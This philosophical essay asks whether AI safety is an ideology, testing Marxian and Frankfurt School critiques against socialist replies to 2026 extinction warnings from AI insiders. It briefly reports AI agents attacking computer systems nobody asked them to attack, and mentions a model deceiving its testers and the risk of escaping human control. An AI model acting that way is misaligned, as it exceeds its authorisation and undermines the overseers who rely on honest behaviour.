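# Is AI safety an ideology? Marxian and Frankfurt School critiques and what they would have to prove

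## What is ideology critique?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, including loss of human control over them. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Concern about these harms grows with the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Many people in the field think a misaligned AGI would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

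Some critics on the left regard AI safety work as ideology, especially the fear that AI could escape control and kill people on a vast scale. They think it serves capital or a small technological elite. Capital here means, as it did for Marx, wealth that its owners invest to make more wealth, and the social relation between owners and wage workers that this requires. A critic may mean that the fear is groundless, that spreading it protects the companies that build AI, or that people have it because of who employs them. These are different accusations, and evidence for one may not support the others.

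Ideology critique is the attempt to show that a set of beliefs misleads the people who hold it, in a way connected to social power. Philosophers have long argued about what this requires, and their arguments are the best available guide to what critics of AI safety would have to prove.

### From Marx to the Frankfurt School

Destutt de Tracy, a French revolutionary aristocrat, coined the word "ideology" in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror to name a science of how ideas arise, as Eagleton recounts in *Ideology* (1994). Napoleon came to see Tracy's circle as a political nuisance. He called them dreamers and windbags and even blamed them for his defeat in Russia, and the word took on the sense of idle abstraction.

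Marx and Engels kept the hostile tone and added a theory. In *The German Ideology*, written in 1845 and 1846, they traced ideas back to material life, meaning how people produce what they need and who controls the means of doing so. They argued that a class on its way to power has to "represent its interest as the common interest of all the members of society". *How Are Ideologies False?* (Leiter, 2025) illustrates this with Marx's account of the French Revolution. Peasants and urban workers did the fighting, believing that political liberties would emancipate everyone, but the liberties mainly benefited people who already had money and education.

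According to Leiter, Marx identifies a second kind of mistake, which is to treat a temporary social arrangement as natural or necessary. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that relief for the poor would only increase the population and so eventually leave them worse off. He acknowledged that the poor were miserable but held that they had to be, and Marx despised this doctrine.

The phrase "false consciousness" comes from Engels, who wrote in an 1893 letter that the ideological thinker's real motives "remain unknown to him". The puzzle behind it is why people who have both the power to free themselves and an interest in doing so don't. Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, finds this puzzle as early as 1832, in a pamphlet by Benbow. Benbow answered that the people do not know their own worth and power, and that the ruling classes encourage this ignorance because they benefit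 from it.

Marx never defined ideology systematically, and later Marxists disagreed about what it meant. Morris, in *Knowledge and Ideology*, describes one tradition that treats ideology as distorted thought and another that treats it as the intellectual weaponry of a class. McCarney (1980), in *The Real World of Ideology*, firmly takes the second view, arguing that ideology for Marx is simply "thought which serves class interests". Such thought need not be false, since, as McCarney points out, all parties to the social conflict in Marx's 1859 Preface fight with ideological weapons, and Marx plainly did not think their ideas equally good. If McCarney is right, someone could show that AI safety is ideology without finding a single error in it, but calling it ideology would then only identify which side it was on and would not by itself be a criticism.

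The Frankfurt School used "ideology" as a term of criticism. The school includes several generations of philosophers and social theorists in the Marxist tradition. It was first based at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, founded in 1923. Its best-known early members were Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, and Jürgen Habermas led the second generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) describes the problem they started from. Marx had expected workers in advanced capitalist countries to carry out the revolution, but by the 1930s German workers showed little sign of revolutionary consciousness, and many would soon embrace fascist politics. To understand why people support social arrangements that harm them, the school added Freud's psychology and Max Weber's sociology to Marx's economics.

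In a 1937 essay, Horkheimer contrasted "traditional" with "critical" theory. Traditional social scientists model their work on natural science and take the existing social order as given. Their facts may be right, and Horkheimer did not object to empirical research as such. But researchers who never ask where their categories come from, or whose interests they serve, can end up reinforcing the order they study. Critical theorists examine the social origins of their own theory as well as its subject matter, with the practical aim of helping people free themselves from domination.

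### Geuss's three senses of the word

By 1981, when the philosopher Raymond Geuss published *The Idea of a Critical Theory*, "ideology" had so many meanings that two people could use it in the same argument and misunderstand each other. Geuss's book is short and dry, and its first chapter mostly distinguishes these meanings. *Paths to Nowhere* (Prosser, 2026) describes him as a long-standing sceptic about treating political questions as primarily moral ones, and his book has some of that sceptical tone.

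In the descriptive sense, a group's ideology is all of its beliefs, concepts, attitudes, values, rituals and the like. Every human group has one, and saying so neither praises nor criticizes the group. An anthropologist could describe the ideology of AI safety researchers in this sense (their vocabulary, their favourite thought experiments, their conferences) without judging whether they are right.

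The pejorative sense of "ideology" belongs to a different project. In the pages that Eagleton reprints, Geuss writes that it starts from the observation that people are deluded about themselves, their position, their society or their interests, and aims to free them from the delusion. Left critics of AI safety nearly always need this sense, because they use the word as an objection.

"Ideology" also has a positive sense, which Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, describes as the ideas of people who seek to change a bad social order. Lenin used the word this way when he called for a socialist ideology. A movement may lack an ideology in this sense and need to build one.

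### Three ways to be ideologically false

Geuss then asks what makes a "form of consciousness", a particular cluster of beliefs, attitudes and dispositions, ideological in the pejorative sense. He gives three kinds of answer (p. 13). It could be something about the beliefs as claims to knowledge (epistemic), what they do in society (functional), or how people came to hold them (genetic).

Epistemic critique covers beliefs that the evidence does not support, as well as some less ordinary errors. People may present a value judgment as a statement of fact. They may mistake a product of human activity for a natural process outside human control, or the interest of one group for the interest of all. They may also fail to notice that a belief they rely on is self-fulfilling. If everyone treats the members of some group as lazy and unreliable, and the treatment makes them so, the belief is accurate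 but cannot justify the treatment. Leiter objects that confusing a group's interest with the general interest is just a false belief, not a special error about what kind of claim one is making. That seems right, and it is simplest to let epistemic critique cover plain falsehood too. The critic must prove that a central belief is false, unsupported, or a different kind of claim from the one its holders take it to be.

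Functional critique calls a form of consciousness ideological because of its effects, namely that it helps to sustain an unjust or oppressive order. Geuss points out that a belief may contribute to an order's stability without being enough to maintain it, and that even a sufficient belief may not be necessary, since another could have the same effect. Showing that the order is unjust is also difficult, because every society frustrates some of its members' wishes, and Marxists themselves hold that unequal power was unavoidable at certain stages of history. If feudal society could not have survived without lords dominating serfs, it is unclear what a critic of the beliefs that supported it is asking for. The critic must therefore prove both that the belief helps to sustain a social order and that people ought to be rid of that order. Some go further and hold that the belief exists because it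 has this effect. Buchanan and Levinson (2024), in *Theories of Ideology*, include this stronger claim in their description of functionalist views. Anyone who makes it must also identify the feedback by which the effect sustains the belief.

Genetic critique examines a belief's origins, such as the class position from which it arose or people's motives for adopting it. The standard objection is that this commits the genetic fallacy, because how a belief arose does not settle whether it is true. Geuss accepts the objection for scientific statements and grants that an unsavoury history is generally only a reason to examine the belief more closely. But Geuss tries to make an exception, modelled on psychoanalysis, for beliefs people hold from a motive they could not acknowledge without seeing that they had no reason to hold the belief at all. Holding such a belief depends on ignorance of the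 motive, so it can fairly be called a delusion. The critic has to prove both the belief's actual origin and that its holders, by their own standards, would give it up if they learned of that origin. Geuss admits that one may wonder whether such cases really exist.

### A worked example

Take the belief that poor people deserve their poverty.

An epistemic critic will notice that the belief combines a claim about causes with a claim about what people deserve. The critic may argue that people who hold it attribute too much to character and too little to circumstance. Social psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error, and Gilabert lists it among the ideas that keep workers attached to bad conditions. The critic may also point out that data on incomes and working hours cannot establish what anyone deserves, so it is a mistake to present the belief as a fact of economics. But as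 Leiter says of a closely related case, differences in talent could be part of the explanation of poverty without being the main part, and then the ideology is only partly false. The critic therefore has to show that the error is central to the belief.

The functional critic needs different evidence, such as evidence that voters who hold the belief reject relief for the poor because of it, or that poor people who hold it blame themselves when they might otherwise have organised. If these people would have acted the same without the belief, the functional charge fails, even if the belief is false. If the effects are real, the distribution of wealth may still not be unjust, and a defender of markets will answer that property rights and inequality eventually make everybody richer. Leiter notes that Marx accepted some of this. Marx thought capitalism was the most effective way to develop productive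 power, and he objected to its morality on the assumption that it had nearly finished doing so.

The genetic critic draws on history and psychology. Leiter cites research on schoolbooks in Britain and Germany in the first half of the nineteenth century, which taught economics and morals together to instil a work ethic in the "lower orders". Someone who learned the belief from such a book was taught it for that purpose. A rich woman might instead hold the belief because it makes her fortune look earned. If she realised this and found that she had no other reason for the belief, she would have to give it up, but she could keep it if she also had good evidence about the causes of poverty and a considered view of what people deserve.

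The three verdicts can disagree. Geuss's example of a belief that sustains domination is the belief that the ruling class is strong and ruthless and that resistance is futile. This belief may be true, and it doesn't make the rulers look legitimate, but it deters people from resisting. Many false beliefs, such as the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, have no known role in sustaining domination. A bad origin can also lead to a good result, as when someone takes up a habit of virtuous action out of pure vanity and the habit is still the right one to have.

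A belief can also serve someone's interests and be true. Leiter gives the example of COVID-19 vaccines, which may have made money for their manufacturers and did greatly reduce deaths. Leiter adds that capitalists have a strong interest in accurate natural science, because they cannot exploit nature effectively without it, and this has no bearing on whether the science is true. Likewise, if a company profits from a warning about AI, that is no evidence that the warning is mistaken.

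### Why one form was not enough

If the forms are independent, a critic could use just one of them. The Frankfurt School could not, because it wanted critique to give people a kind of knowledge that itself brings enlightenment and emancipation, which is how Geuss defines a critical theory on page 2 of his book. So critique has to show people that they are under a delusion. Geuss says that ideology critique is not just "moralizing criticism", because its complaint is that a form of consciousness is false, not that it is nasty (p. 26, reproduced in *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School*, 2013).

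Functional critique alone cannot show that a belief is false. If I learn that my beliefs help to keep me down, I may want to be rid of them, but I have not yet learned that they are wrong. Habermas made this objection to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose functional theory left no room for calling an ideology false, and he thought that relativism would follow. Morris, writing much later, thinks that purely functional critique breeds cynicism. Epistemic critique alone shows that people are mistaken, but not why their mistake should be a political matter. Leiter argues that everyone holds many false beliefs, and that an ideology is distinguished by errors that favour a dominant class at the expense of a much larger one. Genetic critique commits the genetic fallacy unless it links the origins of a belief to the reasons people have for holding it.

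According to Geuss, a belief can be a delusion because of its function or origin if people keep it only because they do not know that function or origin. When the school's members called their theory "dialectical" and claimed that it was superior to its rivals, they meant that it made this connection between the truth or falsity of a form of consciousness and its history and role in society. Of the three parts of the definition, Gilabert keeps the cognitive defect and the stabilising effect but drops the bad origin, arguing that racist doctrines which rank some groups as inferior are ideological wherever they came from, and that their origin is often hard to establish. This simplification is sensible and loses little, because Gilabert still allows that a bad origin can help to explain why people adopt such beliefs or cling to them.

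Whichever combination a critic chooses, the result is a claim to knowledge and is open to the same questions as the beliefs it criticizes, as Geuss insists (p. 75). A critical theory that offers knowledge has to be capable of being wrong, and it is fair to ask its defenders what evidence would support or refute it.

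## Which form of critique do AI safety's left critics use?

In September 2026, three people who worked at or had just left the same AI company warned publicly that AI could do catastrophic harm. Two said it could kill everyone. Socialist writers responded within days, and their replies are easy to compare because they address the same events. Most of the replies use more than one of Geuss's three forms of critique, sometimes in a single sentence, so a reader has to separate the premises before asking what supports them.

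### The September warnings

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic, giving up stock he would have received by staying, and announced that he was also quitting the AI industry. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Andre Damon, in the World Socialist Web Site's *Behind the “A.I. Catastrophe” stampede* (2026), dates the resignation to 8 September, while other accounts give 9 September. Time zones probably explain the difference, since the copy of Coxon's post in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, is timestamped 12:04 a.m. on 9 September.

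The next day Evan Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He thinks that today's models are not very dangerous and that the threat comes from systems now in development that could improve themselves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on Saturday 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, without halting training. He gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. And in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei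 proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and then among governments worldwide. According to Damon, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the essay within hours.

### Four socialist texts and their premises

Richard Seymour replied in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which the American socialist magazine Jacobin published on 16 September. Damon had written on 15 September for the website of the International Committee of the Fourth International, a Trotskyist organisation. Wittekindt answered on 22 September in *Is AI going to kill us all?* (2026), written for the Revolutionary Communist International, which is also Trotskyist.

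*Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance* (Hart-Landsberg, 2026) criticises the wider outlook from which, on his account, worry about AI comes. The article was not a reply to Coxon. It first appeared in the July–August issue of *Monthly Review*, and another socialist journal reposted it on 10 September, when many people were talking about extinction.

| Author | Claim | Form | Left unproved |
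|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour | Language models have no goals of their own, so the theory of rogue AI fails | Epistemic | That a system without such goals could not escape control |
| Seymour | Extinction warnings attract investment and distract from present harms | Functional | That investors and the public react this way because of the warnings |
| Damon | The alarm ties AI to American power and removes it from democratic control | Functional | That this would not have happened without the alarm |
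| Damon | The campaign exists for that purpose | Genetic | That the people spreading the alarm have this purpose |
| Wittekindt | Runaway self-improvement is impossible with today's technology | Epistemic | That the obstacles rule it out and do not just slow it |
| Wittekindt | Uncritical media spread the fear | Genetic | That believers have no better reason for it |
| Hart-Landsberg | Billionaires' ideas about AGI go with a destructive political agenda | Functional | That the agenda depends on the ideas |
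| Hart-Landsberg | Those ideas have roots in eugenics | Genetic | That people who hold them today rely on those roots |

### Sincere people and a sales pitch

Seymour uses the term "criti-hype" to explain why an industry would announce that its product could wipe out humanity. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined it for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition that combines two charges. Critics who feed on hype have believed a company's exaggerated account of its product, which is an epistemic fault. To feed hype is to make the product look more powerful and so help to sell it. An accurate warning could also have this effect, as when an honest report that a new missile can flatten a city makes the missile more attractive to buyers.

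Seymour's epistemic argument is that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that believers in rogue AI mistake a description of the model's behaviour for its cause. If he is right, the theory of rogue AI loses a central step, no matter who profits from it. His argument doesn't rely on any premise about capital, so someone who owned shares in Anthropic could accept it.

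The functional argument is much less developed. A caption beside the essay points out that the warnings haven't hurt business and that a technology able to destroy us all is also one "worth sinking a massive share of society's resources into". But the fact that the warnings haven't hurt business is weak evidence that they have helped it. Anthropic does use the idea in its advertising. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a July commercial about asking "hard questions" of AI. The commercial is evidence that Anthropic was willing to associate its brand with the danger, but not that doing so won over any customers or investors. To show that, someone would have to find buyers moved by the danger itself and not by, say, how well the models write code.

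Seymour also says he doesn't doubt that people like Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, so he can't use the simplest explanation of the warnings, that insiders are lying for money. (Coxon, who gave up both the money and the job, would have been a poor example anyway.) People who believe AI may kill everyone hardly need a commercial motive to say so. Seymour asks why a senior employee would make an "officially sanctioned, even approved" statement of this kind. If the answer is commercial, it must be that Anthropic's managers allow or encourage such statements because the statements bring in money. Evidence for that would be a record of what the managers approved and why.

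However, without this concession the critique would not be ideology critique, because ideology misleads the people who hold it. If Coxon and Hubinger were merely selling claims they didn't believe, Seymour would have uncovered a fraud instead.

Seymour has a better functional argument, which suits sincere believers well. It tries to explain why someone would keep building a technology that they think has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. He writes that "the risk is the justification", because if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. Amodei does reason somewhat like this, writing that a decision not to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. But Coxon feared AI too, and quit. Fear of AI is a reason to build it only if one also believes that somebody else will build it anyway.

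So the companies' justification rests on their belief about rivals, which may be self-fulfilling in the sense that interested Geuss. If each company races because it expects the others to, the expectation is accurate, but the companies have made it so and cannot simply cite it as an excuse. Amodei proposes that they coordinate, which suggests he too thinks the race could be changed. I think this is the most promising argument in Seymour's essay. But it is a criticism of the companies' reasons for building AI, and someone could accept all of it and still think that AI may kill everyone.

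### A real danger used as a pretext

Damon says that the dangers of powerful AI in the hands of profit-seeking corporations are real and that Coxon's warning was genuine. But he writes that the warning "has been seized, amplified and converted into an emergency" that serves to bind AI to the interests of American imperialism.

This grammar leaves out who did the seizing. Damon later lists people who helped, including Barack Obama, Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon and Elon Musk. They agree on very little, but they could still produce a common effect without intending it, and a functional critique would need to show only that. But Damon also says the campaign's purpose is to ensure that the dangers are "never the subject of rational public discussion". It is hard to believe that Sanders and Bannon share this purpose, so Damon would need evidence that particular people held it, such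 as officials or executives who had measures ready and were waiting for an occasion to introduce them.

Damon tries to show the pattern with historical examples. In September 2002, as the Bush administration prepared to invade Iraq, its supporters warned that the smoking gun might be a mushroom cloud. In 2020, politicians who wanted to lift protections against COVID-19 said that the cure must not be worse than the disease. In each case, he says, the warning became a panic that made it possible to carry out measures already prepared.

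The cases don't fit his argument equally well. The Iraqi nuclear threat turned out not to exist, whereas Damon thinks the AI danger is real. The COVID slogan played a danger down, so at most it is a precedent for dismissing AI risk. The two cases do support the modest claim that governments and businesses use fear selectively. That claim is true and makes Damon's account of September worth investigating, but it doesn't establish what happened then.

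Amodei's essay contains better evidence. He promises that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI. A reader who suspects that safety and American dominance are being promoted together can cite that sentence. But the essay also proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible, which fits that suspicion less neatly.

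Damon also claims that Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is self-policing designed to prevent binding regulation. But Amodei called on governments to require other leading companies to adopt it. Two months later, in a sequel Damon could not have known about, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. The sequel weakens Damon's charge but doesn't refute it, because companies sometimes propose a mild law to avoid a strict one. We would need the details of the law to know whether that happened here.

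Because Damon accepts that the danger is real, evidence of it doesn't refute his position. A survey of worried experts, or another incident like the one at Hugging Face, would undermine a critic who had called the fear baseless, but Damon could accept it without changing his view.

Damon gives up the easiest way to call the alarm ideological in Geuss's sense, since he can no longer say that the people who are alarmed are wrong about the danger. He would have to show that they are deluded about something else. The best candidate is probably the belief that American companies and the American state, in protecting their lead, are protecting everyone. That would be the familiar mistake of presenting one group's interest as the interest of all. If Damon does not want to make that argument, he can fall back on McCarney's broader sense of the word, but calling the alarm ideological in that sense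 does not criticize it.

### When the fear is simply wrong

Wittekindt starts by quoting headlines from the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Free Press*, and complains that the media amplified the researchers' claims uncritically. This is a genetic point about the public's beliefs. People who learned about extinction risk from a headline may have no good reason to believe in it. But Hubinger did not get his estimate from the press, so Wittekindt would need a different account of why researchers believe what they do.

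Wittekindt also gives weight to Coxon's admission on television that there is no risk of extinction "right now". This supports his case less than he seems to think, because the admission is consistent with Coxon's original claim, which was about the end of the decade. Hubinger likewise said that the danger lay in future systems.

To his credit, Wittekindt argues separately that the fears have no basis, rather than treating the bad journalism as a refutation. He argues that an AI that rapidly makes itself more intelligent is impossible with today's technology, and that the idea involves a philosophical misconception. Ten days earlier, Amodei had written that this process was already starting across the industry. Unless they mean different things by it, one of them is wrong about a matter of fact, and we can't determine which by class analysis.

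Costello (2026) takes a similar approach in *Beyond the Hype*, written for Socialist Alternative, an American socialist organisation, and describes "artificial intelligence" as more of a clever marketing term than an accurate name for a technology. That may be a fair complaint about the name, but the name doesn't affect what the systems can do.

If Wittekindt's technical argument succeeds, he has shown that AI safety researchers are mistaken, which may be all he needs to reassure his readers. On Leiter's account, though, their belief is ideological only if the error also favours a dominant class. A caption in Wittekindt's article provides some material for this further step. It describes AI models as the product of humanity's collective labour, which a handful of monopolies have appropriated and now sell back to us. But this is an argument about who owns AI. Someone would still have to explain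 how a false fear of AI helps its owners, who might well prefer that their customers weren't afraid of it.

### Billionaires' ideas and billionaires' interests

Hart-Landsberg focuses mainly on power. He says Silicon Valley's billionaires hold "fanciful ideas", for example, that AGI is near and will lead to trillions of sentient beings living happily in space. But he says a destructive political agenda is "underpinning such ideas". The agenda includes more fossil fuel production, corporate tax cuts, subsidies for data centres and the gutting of programmes against climate change and inequality.

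The word "underpinning" covers two claims here. Taken literally, it means that the agenda supports the ideas, so billionaires believe in AGI because of the policies they want. This is a genetic claim about their motives. The functional claim is that the ideas support the agenda by making the policies look acceptable. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, greed might lead a billionaire to believe in AGI without that belief persuading anyone else.

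Hart-Landsberg gives the ideas little role in explaining how the billionaires succeeded. He credits their wealth, control over critical technologies and strong representation in government, and adds that President Trump largely shares their agenda. Anyone with these advantages could probably get a tax cut without appealing to the future of sentient life. To complete the functional argument, he would need to identify a policy that passed because officials or voters believed in AGI.

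He also leaves unclear which ideas he means. He describes effective altruism as a movement whose adherents give high priority to AI safety because they worry that a misaligned AGI could annihilate or enslave humanity. He describes effective accelerationism as the view that nobody should slow AGI down for the sake of existing social and ecological problems. He treats both as forms of transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to overcome their biological limits. But the two groups give opposite advice about how fast to build AI. If the agenda does equally well under either, it doesn't depend on AI safety in particular. If it does better under accelerationism, AI safety may even be an obstacle to it.

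The genetic part of the case is that transhumanism has roots in the twentieth-century eugenics movement. That history is a reason to look for eugenic assumptions in what transhumanists say now, but it wouldn't persuade an engineer who worries about AI because she has watched a model deceive its testers and who has never thought about transhumanism. By Geuss's standard, a critic has to show that her belief depends on the history, and such dependence seems unlikely for many AI safety researchers.

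### From benefit to motive to falsehood

People who call AI safety a sales pitch can easily end up arguing in three steps that the warnings benefit AI companies, that this is why people make them, and that they are therefore false. The first step is a claim about effects. The second needs evidence of a motive, or of a feedback mechanism by which the benefit keeps the warnings going. The third is the genetic fallacy, since it infers that the warnings are false from why people make them.

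The summary at the top of Seymour's essay takes all three steps in two sentences. According to the summary, when insiders warn of extinction, "they mean that their own work is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". This treats something the warning might cause as what the speaker means by it. The next sentence calls the warning an "extinction fantasy". Seymour argues separately in the essay that the theory is wrong, so his conclusion doesn't depend on this sequence, but readers who stop at the summary will see only the flawed argument.

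A quicker way to dismiss future harms is to call only existing ones "real". Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, counts data centres and AI weapons among the things the apocalyptic debate distracts us from. Existing harms are real, but future ones may be too, and the headline's contrast between the two assumes that they aren't. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic is more careful, at least in the summary, where the claim is only that we needn't wait for a potential catastrophe to see the havoc, which could be true even if the catastrophe is likely.

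In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replied to all of these arguments in October and called the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture (bending regulation to serve the industry it is meant to control) "clearly false". Alexander argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be very stupid.

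Alexander's reply is strong against anyone who thinks executives invented the danger to raise their share price. It is much weaker against the functional claim, because an idea can start among outsiders and later become useful to a company. It also does little to undermine Seymour, who believes the researchers are acting in good faith and himself says that technology people have been making such claims for years. Alexander is answering the second step, which some of the critics don't rely on.

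Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the fear helps sell AI, without denying that AI might be that dangerous. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, rejects the fear and also doubts that it helps the companies. Merchant is sure that AI will not exterminate the human race, but thinks the idea may help to fuel the movement against big tech. If Merchant is right, the epistemic charge against AI safety succeeds, but the functional one could fail, because a false belief would be working against capital.

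Other writers on the left want to use the warning themselves. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* uses it to argue that ruthless private companies shouldn't be allowed to shape the future, whether or not extinction is coming. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Eight days before Seymour's essay, Garrison Lovely argued in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that managing AI's existential risks means taking on the industry's concentrated power. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, thinks AGI and its risks are coming and that scepticism about AGI has warped the left's analysis. These writers treat the warning as a reason to take power away from AI companies, which we wouldn't expect if it were a sales pitch.

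## When is a belief about AI risk ideological because it is mistaken?

Suppose a researcher predicts that AGI will arrive in 2028, and it arrives in 2035. Her forecast was false, but that alone doesn't make it ideological. People make mistakes about AI in both directions, and a sceptic who had put AGI a century away would have been further off. For Leiter, the error would also have to favour a dominant class to count as ideological.

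The more specific errors Geuss lists are promising for a critic because each hides a choice. People don't argue about a value judgement they take for a fact, or try to change a social arrangement they take for a law of nature. If they mistake the interest of a few for the interest of all, they won't ask who loses. If they don't notice that a belief is self-fulfilling, they won't realise they could stop it from coming true.

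### Values hidden in arithmetic

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Müller and Spielkamp, who write for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accuse longtermists of passing off values as mathematics. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, they argue that longtermist calculations create an "illusion of neutrality".

For example, suppose a policy lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If we also count ten thousand trillion people who might live in the future, it saves ten billion. The probability is the same in both calculations. The second answer is larger because it rests on a value judgement that people who may never exist should count, and count equally with people alive today. A reader who sees only the final number could easily miss that judgement.

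Müller and Spielkamp also object that the probabilities come from polling experts about unprecedented events rather than from observed frequencies. This is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't show that anyone has confused facts with values. Like a doctor's hunch about a rare disease, an expert's guess about such an event is still a rough estimate of a fact.

The charge succeeds against some arguments for ranking extinction above every other problem. It does little against Hubinger, who estimated a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. A 10 percent chance of everyone now living being killed amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so one can be alarmed by his figure without giving any weight to future generations. One only has to judge that it would be very bad for everyone to be killed. Someone who believes that rights can't be traded against expected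 lives may still refuse to sacrifice present people's rights to prevent extinction, but that belief gives her no reason to think Hubinger's number is wrong.

### Is the race to AGI inevitable?

Companies and governments decide whether to race towards AGI, so anyone who describes the race as a natural process makes the error that Geuss has in mind. Müller and Spielkamp say that many leading proponents of AI describe it this way, and quote Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI". The quotation doesn't quite support them, because knowing how to build AGI doesn't imply that nobody can stop OpenAI from building it.

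*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses a better example, the 2025 account by Kulveit and colleagues of how people might gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over their roles. Kulveit and colleagues attributed this loss to "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", but incentives depend on laws, owners and investors, all of which people can change. Jedlička objects that in such scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, even though conflict has accompanied most large technological changes.

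Still, many of the people most afraid of AI reject inevitability. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) wrote in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that crossing the dangerous threshold "is not inevitable". The article was written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI's extreme risks. In November 2026 the institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). (Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then build better ones again.) Condemning a company for joining this race would make little sense if nobody could prevent it.

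A company might say only that it can't stop the race by dropping out alone. That may be true, and in saying it the company doesn't deny that the race is a social arrangement. The company is mistaken if it then concludes that nobody can stop the race, for instance by law.

### Whose interest is "humanity's"?

In *Marx on AI*, Dillow (2026) objects to writers who ask what "we" are doing with technology. "There's no 'we'", Dillow writes, because capitalists will decide how to use it according to their own interests. Dillow is criticizing three recent books on work, rules and metrics, but the objection is also worth testing against warnings of extinction.

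The charge that a particular interest is being passed off as a general one fails against the claim that AI could kill everyone. Capitalists would die too, so avoiding extinction is about as general as an interest can be. In the post that Wittekindt reproduces, Coxon also distinguishes the companies from the people they endanger, writing that the companies are racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

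Dillow's objection is much stronger against the case for taking the gamble. When Amodei says that a decision not to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, one should ask who will get them. If most of the money goes to shareholders while everybody shares the risk, it is misleading to call the beneficiaries "humanity".

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) raises the question of race, drawing on Sylvia Wynter's argument that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were the human being in general. Silva and Oduro argue that AI safety's scope likewise determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts only as bias. To test this, they had language models classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, using titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the yearly total. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers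 mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

The method explains part of this result. The models had to give each paper one main class, and the definitions put discrimination under ethics, and misalignment, misuse and loss of control under safety. A paper mainly about racist outputs therefore went into the ethics class before the count began. But a paper on misuse could still mention in its abstract which groups are most exposed, and hardly any did.

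Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence from the companies' safety frameworks, which list the dangers that would make a developer add safeguards or hold a model back. Most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but racial discrimination wouldn't trigger either response. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. A company that calls such a framework "safety" without qualification presents protection from some harms as protection in general. This doesn't show that the harms it covers are imaginary or that they threaten only white people.

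### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Jedlička explains self-fulfilling beliefs with the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run. Customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The rumour came true, but anyone who cited the failure as proof that the bank had been unsound would be mistaken.

Forecasts of AGI could work similarly. An investor who expects AGI by 2030 may pay for data centres that bring it closer. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from that September, it reported that it had met this goal and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These dates are plans, and OpenAI chooses what to spend on meeting them, so they are not independent evidence of where technology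 is heading.

The comparison with the bank is limited because any bank can fail if enough customers panic, but no amount of investment can produce a machine that is physically impossible. If AGI can be built, belief in it can affect when it is built, and perhaps by whom. Jedlička argues that people react to what they expect from AI, sometimes by resisting it, so a widely believed warning might help prevent the disaster. A critic who calls the warnings self-fulfilling needs evidence that they have sped AI up more than they have slowed it down.

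### The argument that the fear is false

Even if a critic established all of these errors, the fear of AI might still be correct. To show that the fear is mistaken, the critic has to argue about AI itself.

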